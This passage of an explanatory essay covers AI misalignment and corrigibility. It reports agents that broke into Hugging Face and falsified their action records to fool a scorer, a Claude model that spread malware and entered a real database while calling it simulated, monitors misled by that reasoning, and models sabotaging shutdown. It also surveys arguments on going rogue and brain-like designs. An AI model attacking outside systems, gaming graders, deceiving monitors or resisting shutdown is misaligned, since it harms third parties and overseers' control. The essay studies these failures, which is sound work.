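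The agents soon deduced the secret data without using the assigned flaw. But they believed an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject answers obtained this way. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

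Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, 89 cited solutions or other agents' records, and 21 cited helping other agents. An agent could cite several reasons. An AI model sorted the reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely, so the exact numbers matter less than their order.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but might show the rest how to cheat. One of them, which believed that the scorer would disqualify it anyway, reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Other agents agreed to such experiments only under pressure. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to work together in certain cases, which might explain some of this behavior.

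### Which limits held

The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Among 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents did respect a few limits. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, but checked with the other agents first. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. One agent refused to take part because the activity looked malicious. Another continued the attack but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

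No agent tried to alert a human, and a search of the transcripts found at most six that considered it. The agents put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain small successful tests of this. Their stated reason was always to deceive the automated scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

Pachocki treats the ban on manipulating people as an example of good conduct that was rewarded, then held in one situation but failed in others. A person who objected to the email out of concern for the people affected would surely have objected to the break-in too. The agents seem to have learned a rule about one kind of act, much as the safety-trained models in IBM's example learned to refuse a style of writing. This is a guess based on a single veto, since the investigators agreed with OpenAI not to examine how the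 behavior arose in training.

### A convenient belief

Pachocki's likely example of bent reasoning comes from security incidents involving another company's model. The essay doesn't name the model, but the description fits Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had given it a security exercise with a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it access. The model published malicious software in a public collection that programmers download from. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used what it learned from one of them to enter a real company's database.

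Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that none of this was real. Anthropic tested this by restarting the model at various points with altered evidence. When the signs of a real network were clearer, the model more readily admitted that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same results without the task's history were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The model therefore seems to have concluded that it was in a simulation more because this allowed it to continue the work than because it made an honest mistake.

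The other Claude models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission because the company shared its name with the fictional one. It attacked much less often once Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it usually kept attacking, so its restraint may have been luck.

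Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause. It therefore remains unproven that training on results made the model's character worse, which is what Pachocki's account suggests.

### Was the motive alien?

Carlsmith remarked in 2025 that no AI had yet gone rogue for the sake of a strange long-term goal, and on the evidence so far that is still true. The agents at Hugging Face went rogue in the sense that they knowingly broke out of the limits on their task and attacked an outside company, but their goal was to pass a test. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents.

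Most people can understand the agents' motive. A student who discovers that an exam has no solution may feel entitled to cheat. People also often make the agents' excuses, that the task was impossible and that everyone else was doing it. This fits the persona theory, which predicts that bad behavior will come from familiar human traits.

The comparison with a student is imperfect. Students want good marks to get something else, such as a job, and most would stop well before committing a serious crime against a company that had nothing to do with the exam. Hundreds of agents went that far for a score, and nothing in their reported reasoning suggests that they wanted the score as a means to anything else. People have this motive too, but few would give it so much weight against everything else. If the agents differ from people mainly in such weights, they resemble the city's budget program,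 which also valued some things that people value but left almost nothing for the others.

The agents' behavior fits Byrnes's prediction only moderately well. They showed little concern for Hugging Face, which fits the picture of a mind that treats people as obstacles. But they also made sacrifices for one another and obeyed a veto on ethical grounds. Byrnes would probably answer that these habits are left over from imitation, and that models will lose them as reinforcement learning plays a larger part. The agents also built up discoveries over several days by passing notes and tools to agents that had more time left. In 2025, Byrnes thought public models could not accumulate knowledge this way to any significant degree, and he expected brain-like systems to do so. If models that began by imitating people can acquire this ability, there is less reason to expect developers to abandon imitation.

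Because agents passed on notes, the term "long-term" is also harder to apply. Each agent ran for a few days at most, but some worked on projects that could produce results only after their own run had ended. The group kept the same aim after individual agents had stopped, though that aim still concerned one test.

The lack of stranger behavior is weak evidence that the agents had no unrelated goals. Wijk and colleagues did not study the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. A security test also gives a model little opportunity to pursue an unrelated goal, and if it had one, doing well on the test might serve that goal anyway. A clear counterexample to Carlsmith's view would be an agent that secured its score and then used its access for something else.

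### Reading a model's reasons

Almost everything known about the motives in these incidents comes from what the models wrote while they worked, and those accounts can be misleading. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September, after the experiments with altered evidence, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on Claude's own account.

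Written reasoning is still the best evidence available in many cases, and OpenAI has tried to keep models from disguising it. If developers score only a model's final answer and never the written steps before it, training does not directly reward the model for disguising those steps. The agents at Hugging Face seem to have left their reasoning undisguised. They made extensive efforts to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, which contained the whole plan.

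Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons. First, models now reason while communicating with people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, so they can no longer cleanly separate what they score from what they leave alone. Second, models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, as pretraining improves, models can do more without writing any reasoning down, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

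Golechha and colleagues saw a much smaller model act differently from its written reasoning. In some runs, they penalized the model for drifting too far from the original, a method developers use to preserve good behavior. Under a high penalty, the larger Olmo model often wrote as if it were trying to solve the problem honestly, then cheated without mentioning it. The researchers suspect this is connected to the lower rate of other misconduct in those runs, but haven't shown that it is. If they are right, a penalty that improves a model's behavior in other ways could also make its cheating harder to detect.

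Reasoning that looks honest can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new AI monitors on the transcripts of its three main incidents. The monitors caught two but missed the worst, because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning convinced them that everything was simulated, so no real harm was taking place. Another type of monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this behavior.

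Human investigators face a related problem of scale. Wijk and colleagues had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they left much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

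Pachocki hopes to supplement written reasoning with monitors of a network's internal activity. Anthropic tried this for the Mythos 5 incident. The results weakly suggested that the model was less confident that it was in a simulation than its statements indicated. This evidence helps somewhat but would not settle what the model's goals were.

Developers nevertheless have to judge whether their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. Part of the argument is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is present in most situations but has gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, an analysis of how it trained the new ones, and tests of their behavior. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than it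 believes, and a model that knows it is being watched can change its behavior.

METR examined this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as a best guess. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

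Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. That reason will weaken as the models improve, even if their motives stay the same.

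## Can a system with nonhuman motives still be safe?

If today's models are safe mainly because they are not very capable, developers will need another source of safety as the models become more capable. Carlsmith argues that safety doesn't require giving AI systems exactly the values that people have. He finds it plausible that current methods leave AI systems with strange motives, but denies that catastrophe follows from that alone.

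In this argument, a motive is human-like if it is built from human concepts, even if no person has it. A machine that wanted paperclips, and whose concept of a paperclip matched people's, would have a human-like motive. A nonhuman motive might be an aversion to something that nearly always coincides with lying but isn't the same thing.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of AI that people might try to build. A sovereign AI would want exactly what people would want on reflection, so people could safely let it run the future without being able to stop it. A corrigible AI would have imperfect goals but would accept correction and shutdown. Carlsmith grants that a sovereign's values would have to be almost exactly right, because human value may be fragile, and that current methods can't produce such values. But he doesn't think people should try to build a sovereign. Even one with perfect values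 would take control away from them, since power is as useful for good ends as for bad ones.

Carlsmith aims for an AI that follows instructions and does not "go rogue", meaning that it does not seek power in ways its designers did not intend. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better goal for now, but expect attempts to build it to fail.

### Ranking outcomes and ruling out actions

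An AI that ranks outcomes works out what each action would lead to and takes the one with the best result, while an AI that rules out actions rejects some kinds of action whatever they would lead to. If telling one lie today would save an AI from telling five next week, an AI that wanted to tell as few lies as possible would lie today. An AI that ruled out lying would refuse, even if it could foresee the five lies.

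Carlsmith wants an AI system to check whether an action follows its instructions now, rather than try to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime. The latter goal would give the system a reason to resist shutdown, because a system that is off follows no instructions.

A useful AI must also pursue outcomes. Someone who asks for help growing a company over five years wants a system that plans ahead and persists. Carlsmith thinks an AI could do this because its instructions require it, without caring about the company for its own sake. He compares it to a person who works hard to save children because that is what a virtuous person does. This would be an oddly cold motive in a human, but it might be an advantage in an AI, which would not itself want the company to keep growing after the instructions changed.

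Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents will behave as if they were maximizing a single, consistent utility function, because agents that don't will make wasteful choices. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink they started with. Carlsmith answers that an AI that rules out lying need not have circular preferences at any one time. Each day, it cares about not lying that day. This may put it at a disadvantage, but the size of the disadvantage matters. People who want to succeed usually gain more from energy and charisma than from removing small inconsistencies in their preferences.

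### Four factors in the decision to go rogue

In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith compares an AI's best option for going rogue with its best alternative. The choice depends on how likely the AI thinks it is to succeed and on four features of its motives:

- **Satisfaction:** how much it likes the best option that does not involve going rogue.
- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying.
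- **Failure aversion:** how much it dislikes trying and failing.
- **Ambition:** how much it values the power it would gain.

His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with an even chance of success. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false identity. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job and salary, how she feels about lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and what the money would be worth to her as a fugitive.

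Some invented numbers show how the factors combine. If *p* is an AI's chance of success, let

score for going rogue = 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) − 2

In this example, going rogue earns the AI 10 points if it succeeds (ambition) and loses it 5 if it fails (failure aversion), with 2 points subtracted either way (inhibition). Obeying scores 1 (satisfaction). With a 30 percent chance of success, going rogue scores 3 − 3.5 − 2 = −2.5 on average, so the AI obeys. With a 99 percent chance, it scores 9.9 − 0.05 − 2 = 7.85, so the AI goes rogue. It switches at about 53 percent. The same motives are therefore safe in a weak system and unsafe in a strong one, and no amount of good behavior below that threshold would reveal the danger.

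Changing one motive at a time gives these results:

| Motives | Going rogue, 30% chance | Going rogue, 99% chance | Obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −2.5 | 7.85 | 1 |
| Failure costs 20 instead of 5 | −13 | 7.7 | 1 |
| Obeying is worth 4 instead of 1 | −2.5 | 7.85 | 4 |
| Inhibition is 9 instead of 2 | −9.5 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Success is worth 2 instead of 10 | −4.9 | −0.07 | 1 |

A greater fear of failure strongly affects a system that will probably fail, but the effect shrinks to almost nothing as success becomes nearly certain. When this AI has a 99 percent chance of success, only the changes to inhibition and ambition keep it obedient.

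Carlsmith thinks the traditional case for catastrophe assumes an AI that can take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI has little reason to fear failure, and it can probably find a route that its inhibitions don't cover. Even slight ambition may then be enough to make it try. If takeover is difficult, someone who predicts it has to show that the AI's ambition outweighs all its reasons not to try.

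Developers can also change the AI's options, for example by improving security and monitoring so that *p* stays low. Carlsmith compares this to crime prevention, where people make theft difficult and also teach their children that it is wrong.

Satisfying an AI's preferences may sometimes take few resources. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that if an AI wants a high score from a grader, developers could give it one, as long as they haven't caught it behaving dangerously. Such an offer might have appealed to the agents that attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, but only if they had believed it.

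Yudkowsky and Soares expect ambition to arise by accident. If an AI has a huge mix of preferences, they argue, at least one is likely to be open-ended, which the AI could always satisfy slightly better with more matter and energy. Carlsmith doubts that an AI must have so many preferences. Even if it does, one open-ended preference gives it only some reason to take over, which its other motives could outweigh.

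He worries more that developers will deliberately make AI ambitious because customers want help with long projects. But few customers need an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe. Many useful jobs, such as checking another AI's work for anything suspicious, need only a short time horizon.

### Honesty, schmonesty and cats

If a powerful AI's safety depends on inhibition, it matters whether an inhibition built on a nonhuman concept would work. Carlsmith imagines two AIs that are alike except that the first values honesty and the second values "schmonesty", which led to honest behavior throughout training but differs from honesty in some other cases. The first AI is safe partly because it won't lie to gain power. The second is just as safe unless honesty and schmonesty differ in a situation where lying would bring it power.

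People's concepts differ in this way too. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, may disagree about whether some far-fetched statement counts as a lie. If you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, the small difference between their concepts of lying is a reason to be less sure that Bob will be, but not to expect him to lie.

Image classifiers label most new pictures correctly, even though they don't recognize cats quite as people do. Carlsmith compares choosing a picture that contains a cat with choosing an option that fits a common-sense reading of some instructions. If training can teach the first task well enough to work on unfamiliar pictures, he sees no obvious reason why it couldn't teach the second, as long as the training examples are correct and the AI isn't deceiving its developers. He adds that an AI that might destroy the world must be far more reliable than a program that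 sorts pictures.

Recognizing a cat also tolerates more error than producing the most cat-like image possible. Imagine a classifier that gives pictures of cats 6 to 9 points and other pictures 0 to 3, and labels anything above 5 a cat. It mistakenly adds 0.1 points for every pointed ear. Two ears add only 0.2 points, so no ordinary picture gets the wrong label. But a program that searched for the highest-scoring image could add 10,000 ears for 1,000 points, and the resulting image might contain nothing else.

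Today's image generators produce an ordinary cat when asked for the most cat-like picture possible. Carlsmith leans toward a different test, searching directly for the input that a network scores highest. Asking may not reveal that input, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them.

He thinks ruling out harmful actions is more like labeling pictures than searching for the perfect cat. An honest person discards the dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest one. Even if an AI did search for the most "schmonest" action, the result might be peculiar but need not be a bid for power. Power helps an agent bring about outcomes, but it is much less clear how it would make a present action more schmonest.

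Carlsmith has seen arguments that human value is fragile, but no comparable argument that corrigibility is. Such an argument would have to show that an AI whose reasons for refusing to go rogue were slightly different would probably seek power catastrophically, even though it had behaved identically in training. It would also have to be consistent with how well neural networks already handle cases unlike those they were trained on. This is a good reply to anyone who infers catastrophe directly from strange motives, but it does not establish that a particular AI's version of honesty will keep it honest when the stakes are high.

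### Harmful plans that no rule covers

Yudkowsky and Soares have an argument against corrigibility that doesn't depend on strange motives. An essay on their book's website, *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, points out that solving hard problems means finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles. An AI that can do this can also find ways around its developers' rules. If they teach it not to lie, it may find a harmful plan that requires no lies, and if they forbid that plan, it may find a similar one. Researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbor. There was a small example of this at Hugging Face, where the agents refused to trick a researcher by email but went ahead with the break-in.

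Even very reliable inhibitions can fail when an AI searches through many plans. If an AI's inhibitions miss one harmful plan in 10,000, it will almost certainly reject any single harmful plan it considers. But if it considers a million such plans, about 100 will get through, and it can choose whichever serves its aim best.

In the scoring example, raising inhibition to 9 kept the AI obedient even with a 99 percent chance of success. But that 9 applies only to plans that involve something the AI dislikes. A plan that avoids all of those things has an inhibition of 0, so even with a 60 percent chance of success it scores 6 − 2 = 4, which is higher than the score for obeying.

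The comparison with image classifiers is weaker for a planner that searches for profitable plans its inhibitions will allow. The ordinary photographs that a classifier labels correctly were not selected to fool it. People find adversarial examples by searching for images that do fool the classifier, and the planner runs a similar search against its own inhibitions. Those inhibitions therefore have to work on the cases most likely to defeat them, not just on typical new ones.

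Giving an AI more human-like concepts would not solve this problem. Carlsmith notes that if an AI can take over in a great many ways, the objection applies even to an AI with perfect human ethics, because it could look for a takeover that its ethics allowed.

He replies that developers can block many routes with security and monitoring, so they don't need the AI's motives to block every one. He adds that developers could instruct the AI to behave corrigibly, as people ordinarily understand that, instead of listing forbidden acts, and that other AIs could help find gaps in the instructions.

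Carlsmith also suggests that if an AI pursues an outcome only because it was instructed to, a flaw in how it understands instructions may also weaken that pursuit. The AI might then become less useful instead of more dangerous. This seems right if instructions are its only source of ambition. But training on results can reward an AI for reaching an outcome even when it breaks the rules, and may give it a separate drive to reach that outcome, which would not weaken along with its respect for instructions.

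Developers can't solve the problem by making the rules absolute. Almost any statement has some chance of being false, so an AI that put honesty above everything else might do little except try to reduce that chance. Two absolute rules can also conflict. Carlsmith concludes that rules need a limited weight, enough to outweigh the AI's reasons to seek power but not so much that the AI becomes useless. A limited weight can fail when the AI has more to gain. In the example, an inhibition of 9 would no longer be enough at 99 percent if success were worth 20 instead of 10.

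### Would the rules survive reflection?

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubts that AI systems would hold such rules as deeply as people do. People get satisfaction from thinking of themselves as good and from other people's approval, which strengthens their commitment to their rules. The commenter expects developers to train AI mainly to achieve results in the world. Its rules would then be an outer shell around its planning, and a smarter version would find ways around them.

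An AI that refuses to lie could still build another AI that lies for it. A rule may also stop applying when the AI's understanding of the world changes. Carlsmith imagines an AI that defines lying using concepts from something like Newton's physics. When it later starts to think in something like quantum mechanics, it finds that the definition no longer fits anything.

Carlsmith replies that building an unsafe successor is itself a way of going rogue. If developers can train an AI not to resist shutdown or escape, they can plausibly train it not to build such a successor. One difficulty is that the AI was supposed to be safe because it rules out its own lies without trying to reduce the number of lies in the world, so it has no automatic objection to another system's lies. Developers would have to make sure that its rules also covered the systems it builds.

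Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their pessimism on an older puzzle. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reproduces their account, describes an AI with a button that should switch it from one utility function to another. Before the button is pressed, *U*<sub>1</sub> measures how well the AI follows its user's instructions. Afterward, *U*<sub>2</sub> measures how cleanly the AI shuts down. The AI must leave the button alone and build one into any robots it makes.

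An AI that simply maximizes *U*<sub>1</sub> will try to stop anyone from pressing the button, because it can't follow instructions while it is off. A programmer might therefore give it a combined score, equal to *U*<sub>1</sub> if nobody presses the button and *U*<sub>2</sub> if someone does. This produces a new problem:

| | Expected score if it keeps working | Expected score if it shuts down | What it wants |
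|---|---|---|---|
| Work is going well | 9 | 6 | To keep people away from the button |
| After rescaling the scores | 6 | 6 | Nothing either way |
| After a setback at work | 4 | 6 | To get someone to press the button |

In the last case, the AI might frighten its user into pressing the button. Rescaling the scores works only until the AI's prospects change. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute held workshops on the problem, but nobody found a good solution. The two take this as a sign that accepting correction conflicts with the basic structure of planning.

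Carlsmith thinks this research has focused too much on agents that maximize one utility function over time, and several commenters on the post agree. The puzzle would not apply to an AI that refused to interfere with the button. The failed attempts are therefore good evidence that developers can't easily make an AI corrigible by adjusting which outcomes it prefers, but much weaker evidence about an AI that rules out certain actions.

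The commenters also disagree about experiments in which Palisade Research reported that AI models sabotaged their own shutdown. One commenter says that researcher Neel Nanda investigated and found that the models were mostly confused about which instructions took priority. Someone from Palisade replied that some models still interfered after very explicit instructions about priority.

Uncertainty could also make an AI corrigible. In Russell's proposal, an AI that doesn't yet know what people want has a reason to let them correct it. Carlsmith objects that this reason disappears once the AI has learned enough. The AI might also try to learn faster by scanning someone's brain, whether or not they wanted it to.

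Max Harms, who works at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, would instead make corrigibility the AI's only goal. The commenter who doubted Carlsmith's rules likes this idea because the AI would then use its planning to help keep people in control instead of looking for ways around them. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms in October 2025, researchers had done essentially no experiments on the idea.

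### After the last safe test

Yudkowsky and Soares compare moving an AI from safe tests to real power with choosing a dictator. You could first make a colleague the pretend dictator of a town to see whether he abuses the role. But the townspeople can still beat him up, so you learn little from his good behavior about what he would do with an army. This is like running every test in the scoring example at a chance of success below 53 percent.

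They add that today's AIs may only occasionally meet situations very different from their training, but that a superintelligence would "constantly" meet them, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Even if its concepts matched human concepts in every familiar case, most of its important decisions might be about unfamiliar cases.

Carlsmith thinks an AI could gain intelligence and new opportunities to go rogue at the same time, but that developers could avoid this. They could increase its intelligence only while it has no real chance to go rogue, then test and train it at the new level before giving it more power. Developers would have to hold back a more capable system while they test it, which competition may discourage. They would also have to know which opportunities to go rogue are real.

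They could also keep training the AI on its actual work. If they checked one task in 100 at random and the AI couldn't tell which, the unchecked tasks would look just like the ones it was training on. The AI in the example would still go rogue, because it would have a 99 percent chance of success. But each time they caught it, training would make the behavior less likely. This might work for small offenses, which an AI has many chances to commit. It would not help with an act so serious that people could never recover from it, because the AI might succeed on its first attempt, before training could correct the behavior.

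Both replies assume that the AI isn't pretending to be aligned. Unlike an image classifier, a scheming AI would try to mislead people during testing about how it will perform later. Carlsmith is very worried about scheming, and thinks strange motives could lead to it.

His optimism is mostly about systems of intermediate capability, which could do valuable safety research but could not easily take over. He thinks people could get a great deal of useful work from these systems if they followed instructions about as reliably as current chatbots do. A few copies might misbehave, but most of the others could help deal with the problem.

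Keeping a superintelligence's chance of success low would be harder. People would probably need other powerful AIs to help restrain it, and those AIs might join it or go rogue on their own. In the earlier essay, Carlsmith expects that AI development will by default reach a point where people stay in control only if they restrict what powerful AIs can do, or if those AIs choose not to seize power.

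Carlsmith also concedes that strange motives make every part of this harder, because people can't easily predict how an unfamiliar concept will apply to a new case. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with such motives would refuse power. But he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on that refusal once the AIs are smarter than people, and he shares the two authors' alarm that anyone might have to try. He wants the first AIs that can do safety research to work on alternatives, including ways to build a superintelligence whose motives people can understand and control much more precisely.

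## Making the design more human, or less, on purpose

If strange motives are dangerous partly because people can't predict them, developers could give a system motives that people know from their own lives. They could also try to build a system with no motives at all. Researchers have explored designs of both kinds, and each copies a different part of a person:

| Design | What it takes from people | What it leaves out | What could go wrong |
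|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AI, learning part only | The brain's way of learning | Innate drives, including social ones | It pursues whatever reward its programmers wrote |
| Brain-like AI with social drives | The same, plus sympathy and a wish for approval | Spite, a human body, a human childhood | The drives work differently in a machine |
| Whole brain emulation | Everything in one person's brain | Ideally nothing | It arrives too late, or the copy changes |
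| AI limited to human reasoning | Steps of thought that people can check | Human motives | Less restricted rivals outperform it |
| Scientist AI | Knowledge drawn from human data | Goals | Someone turns its predictions into plans |

### A brain in two parts

Both brain-like designs depend on a theory of the brain that Byrnes sets out in *Two subsystems* (2026), part of the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. On this theory, more than 90 percent of the brain by volume, including the cortex, is a Learning Subsystem that learns from scratch. Its adjustable connections start out random, so its output is useless early in life and gradually improves with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Genes fix most of what it does, such as causing hunger or goosebumps, and it rewards the Learning Subsystem when something happens that is usually good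 for the animal.

A squirrel's cortex and a person's learn in roughly similar ways, but they learn different things, partly because their brainstems may reward different things. A squirrel's might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward gaining status. Programmers similarly train one algorithm to play either chess or Go by changing the reward.

The theory has to explain how fixed circuits can respond to ideas a person learns. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives the example of a scientist who makes a mistake in front of someone they admire. The shame comes largely from the steering part, which has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that other circuits, called Thought Assessors, learn to predict the steering part's reactions from what the person is thinking. For instance, a baby laughs when someone tickles it. As these circuits learn which thoughts go with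 laughter, the child starts to laugh at jokes too.

Some evidence supports the division. Asterisk cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That makes sense if evolution put most of its detailed instructions there and left the cortex to learn. But Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Byrnes's own *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would probably deny that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think it contains innate modules for particular tasks.

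### Human thinking without human wants

Byrnes asks which drives a general AI would need. It probably needs curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to human speech. It doesn't seem to need sympathy, guilt or a sense of fairness. Some sociopaths seem to have little of these, yet they understand science, language and other people well enough to carry out elaborate plans. A developer who copied the learning part of the brain and added only curiosity could therefore get a system that thinks much like a person but doesn't care about anyone's welfare.

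The system would still need some reward for doing useful work. Byrnes notes that if MuZero, a program that learns to play games, always received a reward of zero, it would act at random forever. A programmer who wanted an AI to make money would probably reward it for increasing a bank balance. That reward is easy to code and would work until the system became capable enough to borrow the money or hack the bank. Sympathy is much harder to code, because nobody knows exactly how the brain produces it. Byrnes therefore expects brain-like AI to have "radically nonhuman" motives unless people work to prevent it.

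Jeff Hawkins, who also divides the brain into two parts and is trying to reverse-engineer the cortex, sees no such danger. He argues that a cortex by itself has no goals, just as a map has none. Byrnes agrees about the cortex but replies that nobody plans to build one alone. A useful AI will also have some kind of steering part, and the AI's safety depends on what that part rewards.

A kind upbringing would not be enough either. *Two paths forward*, a later post in the series, points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes from birth, sometimes with terrible injuries as a result. Children learn kindness from kind parents because they have drives that respond to kindness. A brain-like AI would also keep learning after its "childhood", so it might drop habits that no longer earned reward.

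This argument doesn't directly apply to language models, which imitate people instead of starting with only a reward. Lacking a hypothalamus does not prove that language models lack human-like wants. Asterisk adds that if they can become general AI without a more brain-like design, we can learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's model of the brain.

### Building in sympathy and pride

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers which drives a programmer should add to an AI. One candidate is Sympathy Reward, which makes a person feel good when a friend is happy and bad when the friend suffers. Another is Approval Reward, which makes a person feel good or bad depending on how the friend feels about them. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* illustrates Approval Reward with an acquaintance called Zoe. If she is paying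 attention to you and seems pleased, you feel good, so you come to want her to like you and what you do. Byrnes thinks this grows into pride in being a certain kind of person, even when nobody is watching.

In people, similar circuits make an enemy's suffering pleasant. Byrnes would leave that out of an AI's design, though he warns that a system without spite might be worse at understanding the emotions of people who feel it.

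Sympathy alone could be disastrous, because a powerful system that wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. A wish for approval discourages this, but it also encourages flattery. Some invented numbers show how the two might interact. Suppose an AI that runs a town's health service scores each plan by

score = *w* × pleasure + approval

where *w* is the strength of its sympathy.

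| Plan | Pleasure | Approval | Score if *w* = 0.5 | Score if *w* = 1.1 | Score if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people what they want to hear | 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 6 |
| Improve the clinics | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 8 |
| Drug everyone into bliss | 10 | −6 | −1 | 5.0 | 14 |

The AI improves the clinics only if *w* is between 1 and about 1.14. Byrnes argues that some workable setting should exist, because very weak sympathy would do nothing and very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else, but he admits that this doesn't identify the setting. The workable setting may also change as the system becomes more capable. If the AI invented a drug that gave twice as much pleasure, no value of *w* would make it choose the clinics. Byrnes hopes pride will work more like a refusal to be the sort of AI that drugs people than like a quantity to trade against pleasure.

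Human sympathy responds to things like faces and voices, and hardly anyone feels it for bacteria. He also worries that an AI might feel as little for people, or might care so much about teddy bears that it gave them resources that people needed.

Great power might also make the wish for approval a weaker safeguard. Perhaps people behave well partly because they might get caught if they didn't. A superintelligence that wanted admiration could brainwash everyone into admiring it, then alter their brains so that they could admire it more. Byrnes raises this worry but also gives reasons to doubt it. People sometimes care how they would look to a fictional character, whom they can't brainwash. Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, stayed "pretty sane and humble" despite his great power, in Byrnes's view. Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive extreme power, but only if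 they arise in the right way. One politician is weak evidence for this, and no politician has had nearly as much power as a superintelligence would.

Byrnes suggests that it might be better to start with a strong dislike of confusion than with a wish to please. In some people, he thinks, this dislike grows into pride in working out what is true and telling others. An AI that learned honesty from its trainers' approval might instead learn to seem honest, which is easier than being honest. It would be like a man who becomes a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, rather than because he loves wine. Byrnes's favorite plan is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" of an AI, which would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people its conclusions even if they disliked them.

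Several steps toward this remain unsolved. The parts of a learned network aren't labeled, so programmers would have to find the ones that represent human feelings, without a complete account of human emotions. They would then have to make the system detect people's feelings, perhaps through videos and conversation, and connect what it detected to its reward.

Teaching the system which acts count as honest creates a dilemma for programmers. If they keep labeling acts, the system will eventually reach situations that they misjudge, and it will learn their mistakes. If they stop, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old labels no longer mean what they did.

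Even a successful version would not be much like a person. *Two paths forward* notes that it would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, and that it could have ten times as many virtual neurons as fit in a brain. Its designers might understand only a fifth of the relevant brain circuits. Most people with similar drives behave well, but the designers could not assume that it would too. They would need to know how drives and experience together produce a person's morals, and nobody knows that yet.

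Byrnes writes of his favorite plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", though every alternative he can think of seems worse to him. The plan could fail even if the AI were honest and right, because people might not believe its warnings.

### Copying one person's brain

Whole brain emulation would copy every drive, so designers would not need to understand each one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both give the same outputs as a brain, but an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of physical detail.

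A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation of that person. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. A true emulation of the person's brain would recall the memory or report that it had none. If a person's values depend on the physical state of their brain, a faithful enough emulation would share those values, including any that the person had never put into words, so nobody would have to write a reward function or infer the values from behavior.

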